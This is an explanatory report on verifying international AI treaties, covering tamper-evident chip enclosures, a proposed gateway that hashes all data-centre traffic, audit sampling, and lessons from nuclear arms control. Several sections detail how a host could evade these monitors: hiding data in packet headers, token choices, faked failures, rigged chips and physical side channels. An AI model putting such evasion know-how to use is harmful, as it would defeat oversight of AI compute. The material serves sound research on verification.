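If the equipment only has to report, its enclosure may not need to stop every intruder. Ansari argues for tamper evidence because a state's laboratory could probably defeat the protection on individual chips but could not economically defeat it on thousands. Petrie and Aarne agree that tamper evidence is enough for checking what chips have done. They think guaranteeing what chips will do in future requires an enclosure that can disable the chip.

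Suppose a host has 100,000 chips and tampers with 2,000 of them to hide a training run. An inspector who examines 200 at random has a 98% chance of picking at least one altered chip. Los Alamos's success at defeating seals suggests that inspectors would miss some tampering, but even if they recognized it only half the time, the chance of catching the host would be 87%. If the host needed to alter only 100 chips, a perfect examination of 200 would catch it just 18% of the time. Tamper evidence therefore works best while prohibited training needs many chips. It does not help against a backdoor added before the enclosure was closed.

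Tamper-evident enclosures are also simpler, since they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism. If one in a thousand self-destruct mechanisms went off by mistake each year, a host with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them, worth about $3 million. The host could afford that loss but would worry more about an enemy setting off all the mechanisms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but the host would have to verify that separation.

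The main objection to tamper-evident enclosures is that breaking one doesn't stop anyone from using the chip inside. Scher and Thiergart write that tamper evidence "needs to be paired with enforcement". If inspectors come every six months and a prohibited training run takes three months, the host could finish the model before anyone sees the damage. More frequent inspections or continuous cameras would reveal the damage sooner, but a state that has decided to leave the agreement may not care about being caught.

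Other states could respond with wider inspections, a demand to pause the data centre, or sanctions. They would have to act before the host finished training, because they could not reliably recover every copy of the model afterwards. Tamper-proof equipment would give them more time if it could withstand a state's attempts to break it, but nobody has shown that for AI chips. For now, tamper-evident equipment is the more realistic choice, provided inspections are frequent and the parties agree in advance how to respond to a broken enclosure.

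## Can data centre traffic be monitored without a chip both sides trust?

Monitors inside or beside AI chips would need processors that both sides trusted, and nobody can yet show that a modern processor has no hidden circuits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, proposes monitoring the data centre's cables instead, because secret computing is of little use to a host that can't get the results out of the building. A gateway, so far only a design, would hash all data entering or leaving the data centre, and the inspector could later ask the host to account for any of it. Each side would rely on its own processors, and the only parts both would have to trust are simple optical ones.

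### A host that fears getting caught

The design assumes a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for someone who cheats only when detection is unlikely. Monitoring deters such a host if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, is greater than the expected gain. If a secret project is worth 10 to the host and it would lose 100 if exposed, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it.

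Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that this reverses the usual problem of computer security, in which a defender guarding a secret loses after one breach. Here a covert cheat loses after being detected once, so inspectors can combine several imperfect checks. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group, and Cankaya invites experts to point out mistakes.

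The assumption fits a state that wants the agreement to survive, but not one that is about to leave and no longer minds being caught. Cankaya also acknowledges that a host could rehearse attacks on a replica of the equipment at home and use only those that worked reliably.

### Inside the gateway

Data travels through a network in packets, each with contents and a header that helps deliver it. Some header fields can hold almost any value, so a host could hide messages in them. For example, when a data centre opens a connection, it typically chooses one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice can carry nearly 15 bits.

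The gateway would usually sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the encryption used on the internet. It would handle an outgoing packet in five steps:

1. A component called an active warden overwrites the free header fields with zeros or random values. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right place.
2. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets could also carry a message.
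3. Another processor hashes the contents of a group of packets.
4. The hash goes to the inspector over a separate fibre, while the packets continue to the customer.
5. The host stores the contents in case the inspector asks about that hash later.

The host can't change the contents afterwards without changing the hash. But an inspector could discover very short contents by guessing. AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a typical model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the inspector could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matched.

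Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialized chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing about 100 packets together.

### Glass instead of a trusted chip

If the inspector supplies the processor that computes the hashes, the host has to make sure that the processor sends out only the hashes, because it handles the host's private data.

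The host can use an optical splitter on the outgoing fibre to get a copy of every bit sent to the inspector. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together, so that light entering one divides between both. It has no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The host then computes the same hashes from its own record of the traffic and compares them with the copy, which reveals any extra or altered bit.

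A rigged processor could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The host therefore adds its own device, which converts the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, sent on a new schedule. The host's device could itself change the hashes, so a second splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the inspector's processor, which compares it with the original.

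Some links should carry data in only one direction, such as the one that brings the inspector's questions into the building. These links use a data diode, which has a laser but no light sensor at the sending end, and a sensor but no laser at the receiving end. The host can also attach splitters to check that no light is travelling the wrong way.

The host might also fear that the inspector's gateway could edit its traffic, for example to sabotage a model. Splitters before and after the gateway would let the host compare the traffic entering it with the traffic leaving it.

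A splitter shows only what travels through the fibre it is attached to, so it would not reveal a radio transmitter hidden in the inspector's processor. It is also unclear what should happen when the two sides' processors give different results. Cankaya's open questions include how to build an alarm channel that a hostile state could not compromise.

### A coin toss between rivals

The warden needs random values for some header fields, because predictable ones would let outsiders hijack connections. But whichever side chose those values could use them to send hidden messages. The two sides therefore generate each value together, using a coin-flip protocol. Here is an example with four-bit numbers:

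1. The host's device picks 1011 and the inspector's device picks 0110.
2. To commit, each device sends the other a hash of its number plus some long random padding. Without the padding, the other side could try all 16 possible numbers.
3. To reveal, each device sends its number and padding, and the other checks them against the hash.
4. To combine, both devices compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result is 1101.

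Each device commits to its own number before it receives the other's, so the result is random as long as at least one of the numbers was chosen randomly. The devices prepare these values in bulk and use them in a fixed order to avoid slowing the traffic. Both sides can check through their splitters that the warden used the right values.

The device that reveals last has the result first, so the side controlling it could program it to fake a failure when the result is unfavourable. The two sides would have to keep track of such failures.

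### Following one request

Suppose a customer asks an AI model to summarize a contract. In the wider system that Cankaya's working paper describes, the request enters a pod, a group of racks that work together, and the summary leaves by the same link. A network tap hashes this traffic in slices, without detecting where the request begins or ends. Both sides note when each hash arrives, because the tap's own timestamps could carry hidden information. The host stores the traffic and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which request.

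Weeks later, the inspector picks one of those hashes at random and sends it through a data diode to an isolated auditing facility in the same building. The host supplies the request, the summary, the model's weights and details of the hardware and software it used. None of this leaves the facility.

At least three computer systems are inside, one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Each receives the same data, checks that the data produce the original hash, and reruns the model to test whether it gives the same summary.

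Re-running a large model takes fast AI chips, which the inspector may not trust. Cankaya proposes pairing them with a small, simple computer that the inspector does trust. This computer gives the fast chip the inputs but not the expected answer, then checks the chip's output against that answer. A rigged chip therefore can't simply copy the answer that would pass. However, the host supplies the inputs and might be able to hide a cue in them for a chip it had rigged.

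The three systems also check whether the work followed the rules, for instance whether the model was on an approved list. If their verdicts match, a short result goes to both sides through the same arrangement of splitters and re-timing. When nothing is wrong, the result could repeat the hash that the inspector asked about.

If the host can't produce data that match the hash, it fails the check. If the re-run gives a different summary, the two sides investigate whether the host lied or something malfunctioned. If the three systems disagree, no result leaves the facility, and that also leads to an investigation.

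The inspector can recheck old hashes with better software, so a cheating host has to anticipate what future software will detect. But only the host keeps the full record, so the hashes would be of little use if it stopped cooperating, though that would at least be an obvious breach.

### The sampling arithmetic

If a share *p* of workloads break the rules and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is 1 − 0.999^3,000, or about 95%.

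| Workloads checked | Chance of a find if 0.1% break the rules | Chance of a find if 1% break the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many workloads a data centre runs. However, the 95% chance of finding a violation with 3,000 samples assumes that every check is reliable. If checks recognized only half of the violations sampled, that chance would fall to about 78%, and the inspector would need about 6,000 samples to bring it back to 95%.

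In Cankaya's example, a group of 200,000 AI chips answers about 17 billion requests a day, so even 0.1% of those requests is 17 million. If a host made only 1,700 forbidden requests in a day, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 0.03% chance of including one. Random sampling is therefore suited to detecting large-scale violations, such as routinely running an undeclared model. If the host made only a few requests for help with a weapon, an inspector would probably miss them without another reason to look at them.

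Sampling also covers only work that leaves a record. If a secret job sends nothing through the gateway, the inspector has no hash to pick. The inspector would then have to notice that the declared work didn't account for all the chips' time, or stop the results from leaving by another route.

### Hiding messages in the answers

The gateway can clean up a packet's header but can't rewrite the answer sent to a customer, so a host could hide information in that answer through small choices between likely words.

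Re-running the model should expose a hidden message, but AI chips don't always give the same answer twice. They round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of addition, which can vary between runs. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. An inspector who tolerates such differences leaves the host some room to hide a message.

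Cankaya and colleagues estimate that room at about 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the host controls every answer and runs the chips at full capacity. This channel would still be by far the largest leak through the gateway.

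A later paper, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), suggests that this leak is largely fixable. Cankaya found that models gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the hardware type, software, weights, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size (the number of requests a chip processes together) changes from moment to moment, and the host could record it as a single number for each step. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduced the exact results of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so the inspector wouldn't need the same hardware as the host.

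A few programs for compressed models were the exception. In these, the order of addition depended on which part of the chip finished first. A treaty could forbid those programs. The experiments covered models answering requests, not models being trained, and the software mostly reproduced parts of one small model. Cankaya had not optimized the software for speed.

Faked hardware failures would leak much less. If the host cuts off an answer and blames a failure, the point where the answer stops can carry about 13 bits. At normal failure rates, a centre with 200,000 chips would have about 96 such chances a day, enough to leak roughly one kilobit.

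The inspector could also use faults to leak the host's secrets. Suppose its computer in the auditing facility reads one bit of the host's model during each audit, and disagrees with the other two computers whenever that bit is 1. The disagreement blocks the result, so the inspector learns the bit from outside the facility. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults. The limit would have to be low, because which audit has the fault also carries information. A single fault placed in one of 1,024 audits can convey 10 bits. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter for secrets as valuable as model weights.

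Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the auditing facility, so that the inspector's computers never handle the host's data. These proofs are slow. Cankaya calculates from published results that proving one run of a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 13 minutes on one chip. With 100 chips, a host could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, enough to rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence. But nobody has yet shown that such proofs can reproduce an AI chip's exact rounding with a practical amount of computation.

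### Getting around the gateway

The design works only if all data going in or out passes through the gateway. The host owns the building, so it could bypass the gateway by laying a hidden fibre, putting a radio in a server or having someone carry out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes many possible side channels that could carry data past a traffic monitor. Researchers have used ordinary memory chips as radio transmitters, sending 100,000 bits a second through 15 cm of concrete. Others have used ultrasound to send 17 million bits a second through 6 cm of steel. Power cables can carry several million bits a second.

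Estimates of these channels are still changing. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, last updated the month before, listed about 1,000 bits a second at three metres as among the fastest rates for radio signals from memory chips.

MIRI aims to limit hidden channels to a few kilobits a second rather than block every bit. At that rate, leaking a 70-gigabyte model would take more than three years. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, *C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*), gives the most data a channel can carry per second (*C*), based on its range of frequencies (*B*) and the strength of the signal relative to the noise (*S*/*N*). To hold a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second, the signal has to be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

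Inspectors can weaken the signal and add noise. The proposed defences, for each group of eight racks, include:

- a sheet-metal enclosure, with bends in every opening for air and cables;
- a radio jammer whose noise pattern the inspectors know, so they can subtract it and listen for anything else;
- filters on the power cables;
- a clear tank in which the cooling water falls through air, because sound and electrical signals can travel along an unbroken column of water;
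- a plate of tempered glass under each rack, which shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel.

Guards, cameras and unannounced inspections would protect all of this, and inspectors would sometimes take servers apart. MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and the cost of the power filters is especially uncertain because manufacturers mostly make them by hand.

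A limit of a few kilobits a second is sensible for protecting model weights, but text takes up much less space. At five kilobits a second, a host could send out 54 megabytes a day, or roughly nine million words, which is easily enough for the conclusions of a secret research project. To send that much, the host would have to hide the channel from the inspectors' sensors all day, but a single useful answer might take only a few seconds.

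The defences also do little about information going in. Customers' requests can contain almost anything, including hidden instructions, and the gateway doesn't rewrite them.

### Why internal traffic is harder

Taps on the cables between AI chips could detect secret work directly, even if its results never left the building. But they would have to handle far more data than taps on the building's outside connections. Cankaya calculates that a unit of 256 chips answering customer requests sends less than one gigabit a second to the outside world. Its links to other units can carry about 205,000 gigabits a second.

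Inspectors could not store all the traffic in a data centre, so Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every optical link and recording a random 0.01% of the data. The data that chips exchange during training are so distinctive that even a small sample could be compared with the declared work. But splitters divert some of the light, and many of these links have little to spare.

Copper cables are harder to monitor than optical fibre, because nobody can split an electrical signal passively. A tap would need active electronics and probably the manufacturer's help. The newest systems connect more and more chips with copper inside a single rack. Cankaya expects that one planned Nvidia rack could train a model as advanced as today's best without any of the training traffic reaching an optical link.

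Encryption is another obstacle. The host can usually save its keys and give them to the auditing facility later. But confidential computing, a feature meant to make AI chips more secure, hides the keys even from the machine's owner, which could make the traffic impossible to check.

The estimated costs are low, although they leave out guards and inspections:

| Equipment | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Taps on outside traffic | Under 0.01% of the data centre's cost |
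| Taps on internal traffic | About 0.2–1.5% of the data centre's cost |
| Host's storage for a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips | €22.5 million, under 1% of the data centre's cost |
| Side-channel defences | About 0.1–0.5% of the price of the racks |

Cankaya estimates that the parts needed to monitor a centre with 200,000 chips would cost $885,000, even allowing for 100 times the expected traffic, compared with $9.3 billion for the centre itself.

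Supply may be a bigger problem than price. Sampling internal traffic worldwide could take about 390,000 optical switches. According to one forecast, manufacturers will make just over 50,000 in 2029, though demand from a treaty could raise production. Cankaya recommends monitoring external traffic first, then the links between chips and data storage.

### Has anyone built it?

Nobody has built the gateway in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They expect a demonstration device to take a small team of engineers a few months.

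Many of the parts exist separately. Stock exchanges use network taps to record trading, and Deutsche Börse installed 60 in Frankfurt. Researchers at Rice University built an active warden from a programmable network switch, but they designed it for an owner who trusts the device. Cankaya knows of no warden built as a fixed circuit, which would be harder to tamper with.

The defences against side channels have no prototype either. MIRI expects states would want to build one and have experts attack it before relying on the design.

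Some related equipment has reached the laboratory. The engineering company Amodo Design has begun testing memory wipes, in which an inspector fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks it for parts of that data within a time limit to show that no room is left for a hidden model. Amodo also supplied the sensors for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which checks declared work by measuring the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200. Both methods could support the gateway, but this work does not test the gateway itself.

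Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy within weeks or months. States may be able to buy the parts that quickly, but two rivals would probably take much longer to approve the gateway, the auditing facility and the enclosures, and to agree on who guards them. The splitters would probably be the quickest to approve, since both sides can see how they work.

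## Where does the comparison between warheads and data centres fail?

A warhead inspection can give its result as a few red or green lights, because the inspector asks fixed questions about an object that doesn't change. A data centre runs new computations every second, many of them for outside customers, and the inspector has to find out whether any of them broke the rules.

Nuclear inspectors can also compare a physical measurement with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) write in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that AI has no equivalent test for whether a system will do harm. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that inspectors therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, rather than whether a substance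 is present.

An agreement can avoid much of this problem by limiting things inspectors can count, such as chips and operations. A limit on operations works rather like a limit on plutonium, but it goes out of date much sooner.

### Faster rules and slower detection

The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, but AI development has a cycle of 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given capability each year, then after three years a limit of 10^24 operations would allow a model as capable as one that needed 8 × 10^24 when the agreement began. Ansari adds that developers can improve a finished model by training it further, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computing, or by letting it compute for longer on each question.

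The parties could lower the limit regularly, but nuclear inspectors' powers have often changed slowly. In the 1990s, the IAEA could adopt some new inspection methods by majority vote. Changes that each state had to ratify took years longer, and fewer states accepted them.

Nuclear arms control could also tolerate slow detection. The United States accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty about five years after Russia began developing the missile. Five years after the accusation, Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of them, less than a fifteenth as many intermediate-range missiles as the Soviet Union had before the treaty. The delay probably did little military harm. In AI, five years would span two to ten development cycles, and a prohibited training run might take only a few months. This is probably the most serious difference for anyone who hopes to copy the nuclear model.

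### Leaks, owners and numbers

A rival who stole a warhead's design would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium and somewhere to build the weapon, whereas one who stole a model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. Ansari notes that nothing physical limits the copying of weights, although the largest models take up terabytes, which may make a theft easier to notice. But a stolen model may be outdated within two years, while a warhead design can stay sensitive for decades.

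McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* that governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI. A government that signed an AI agreement would therefore be opening those companies' property and trade secrets to inspection. There is some precedent for this, since the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants. Hiring inspectors may be harder because of pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

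New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, whereas a single data centre can hold more than 100,000 AI chips. Chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at a border can't find them, and they leave no traces like the uranium particles inspectors found at Varamin. But only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so new ones should be easier to account for than uranium, which comes from many mines.

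### Baker's case for guarded optimism

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, acknowledged several of these differences but still found reasons for optimism. Baker, who did most of the research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, reviewed treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Russian arms limits, and nuclear test bans. In each category, the strongest widely used verification system had no known major failures. Weaker earlier systems did fail, most seriously when IAEA inspectors missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria.

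Baker then identified the main obstacles that an AI agreement would face and looked for a nuclear system that had overcome something at least as difficult:

- **Secrecy.** The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Under New START, inspectors counted warheads on opened missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' shape.
- **Cost.** Baker roughly estimated that inspecting data centres would cost no more than, or about as much as, the nuclear inspections that states already accept. This assumed that ordinary consumer chips did not provide a loophole.
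- **Lack of precedent.** IAEA safeguards at first covered only research and experimental reactors. They later expanded to all declared nuclear facilities and then, in many states, to the search for undeclared ones.

Baker concluded from this that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had handled. Baker called the necessary preparations "tall orders". Researchers would have to develop secure, private and affordable ways to check chips, and states would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with powers they could expand quickly when they had the political will.

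Starting early is good advice, but the track record justifies less optimism than it seems to. Baker found at most a few known attempts at serious violations under the strongest systems. If there were three attempts and inspectors detected all three, the true detection rate could be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Cheating that went undetected would not appear in the record. Baker also considers the obstacles mostly one at a time, but an AI agreement would face them all at once.

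Researchers have designed many devices, but no two rivals have approved one, and no initial inspection system exists. Ansari expects the most demanding mechanisms for a multilateral treaty to take at least six to eight years.

### Is the comparison still useful?

Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, and found repeated objections to an "IAEA for AI". Critics pointed out that software is hard to monitor, that the IAEA has its own enforcement problems, and that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because it can teach us that a nuclear policy won't work for AI. This is a good defence of studying the history, but it doesn't show that any particular instrument or rule would transfer.

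Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools separately. Krawec rated a shared database of public information about AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Krawec rated voluntary reporting by companies as moderately feasible, but gave compulsory inventories of data centre hardware a low rating because no central body has the power to demand them.

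Those ratings are discouraging because the tools that are easiest to copy provide the weakest evidence. Without a reliable inventory, inspectors can't tell whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' time.

### One false alarm a day

Suppose inspectors check 3,000 pieces of work a day at each of about 330 data centres, or roughly a million in total. If faults make honest work fail one check in a million, the inspectors will get one false alarm a day on average, or 365 a year. If cheating caused one more alarm that year, an inspector who investigated a single alarm at random would have a 1 in 366 chance of picking it.

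Without special precautions, the error rate would be far higher. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same request 1,000 times, always choosing the word it rated most likely, and still produced 80 different answers because of rounding. The paper's method gives the provider and the checker the same random numbers for choosing words. More than 98% of tokens then match, but a 300-token answer could contain several mismatches even when the provider is honest.

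Their method therefore measures how far the answer differs from what the checker's copy would have produced, and raises an alarm only if the difference exceeds a threshold set from honest runs. It reliably detected when a provider had substituted a heavily compressed version of the model. But when they allowed two types of Nvidia chip, honest results from one model varied more, and a small change in its settings became harder to detect. Some of their results also assume a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate may be acceptable for a customer checking a supplier, but a million checks would produce 10,000 false alarms.

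Cankaya's work on exact repetition could remove most of the rounding problem if the host records how it ran each job. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) reports that all 44 test calculations gave identical results every time on one machine, but warns against assuming this holds on other hardware. Inspectors would have to repeat such tests for each approved combination of chip and software. To show with 95% confidence that honest work fails less than once in a million checks, they would need about three million checks without a failure.

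### Telling an error from cheating

If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, they would accuse an honest host almost every day, but if they got used to ignoring mismatches, a cheating host could hide violations among them. They therefore need a way to investigate a mismatch before anyone makes an accusation.

They could start by repeating the check on the stored data with different computers. If the mismatch disappears, the auditing equipment was probably at fault. If it remains, they could test the chip that did the original work and check more work from the same chips and the same day. Suppose they check another 10,000 pieces of work. At an error rate of one in a million, they would have about a 1% chance of finding another mismatch. If the host had falsified 0.1% of the work, they would expect to find about ten.

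A broken chip could also cause a cluster of mismatches, so inspectors would need to test the chip. A host might cause harmless faults on purpose so that inspectors get used to dismissing them.

Arms control treaties left disputed findings to joint commissions or, as at Votkinsk, to visiting experts. Under New START, the United States raised questions with Russia through diplomats and the treaty's commission, even as it certified for years that Russia was complying. Under START I, Russia disputed whether the United States had destroyed enough of one type of missile, but the disagreement did not end the treaty.

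The INF Treaty's commission failed to resolve the accusations that ended the treaty in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues say this was partly because the two governments did not make full use of the commission. They advise governments to raise doubts early and in private, because positions harden once a dispute becomes public. This is sensible advice for misunderstandings, but if Russia had deliberately built a banned missile, discussion alone would not have removed it.

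A commission of diplomats could not examine an alarm every day, so technical staff would have to clear routine alarms and pass on only those they could not explain. They would also have to work much faster than the IAEA sometimes does. For 2021, the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with its strongest safeguards agreements had undeclared nuclear activities.

Governments may also be reluctant to accuse each other of violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a challenge inspection of another, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has ever taken place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that such inspections go unused when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. They propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. This could work if the trigger required a cluster of unexplained mismatches,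 but if a single mismatch were enough, there might be inspections every day.

### How much checking have states accepted?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues based their work on an Uppsala University database of arms control agreements. In April 2026, about sixty people spent two days searching it for lessons for AI. Their results are preliminary, and other researchers should check them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties. They found that the parties to bilateral treaties inspected each other in 95% of cases, while in multilateral treaties an international institution supplied the inspectors in about 47% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. A US-Chinese agreement might therefore resemble START more than IAEA safeguards, even though its equipment would have to monitor continuously, as the IAEA's does.

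Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 according to how much verification they required. The score takes account of things like inspectors' access and whether inspections happen automatically:

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.7 |
| New START | 56.8 |
| INF Treaty | 53.7 |
| 2015 Iran nuclear deal | 48.8 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36.5 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.8 |
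| Seabed Treaty | 13.8 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers extremely dangerous weapons but requires very little checking. Wan, Miars and colleagues think the politics of the negotiations explain such cases better than the danger does. The United States and the Soviet Union could both demand strict inspections because they had similar power and similar reasons to want them.

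The researchers chose the weights themselves, and the scores measure what agreements required rather than how well the rules worked. The Iran deal, for example, scores nearly as high as the INF Treaty, although Iran later disabled monitoring cameras. The researchers expect states to accept AI reporting rules and checks triggered by particular events more readily than deep access to AI systems or training data. If they are right, the equipment that would give inspectors the best evidence may be the hardest to get states to accept in a treaty.

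### The end of New START

Strict verification has also become rarer. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, examined 128 agreements dating back to 1817 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. It counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, so for the first time in decades no treaty provides for monitoring of the two largest nuclear arsenals. Inspections had stopped much earlier. The United States and Russia suspended them during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. The inspection equipment does not appear as a cause in any of these accounts.

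The expiry weakens Baker's argument, though it does not change how well past systems detected violations. Baker treated what states had once accepted as evidence of what they might accept for AI, but the United States and Russia no longer accept those inspections from each other. Mayhew and colleagues also worry that future negotiators will have less experience to draw on. McNamara names the United States and China as the leaders in AI, and they have never inspected each other under a nuclear arms treaty.
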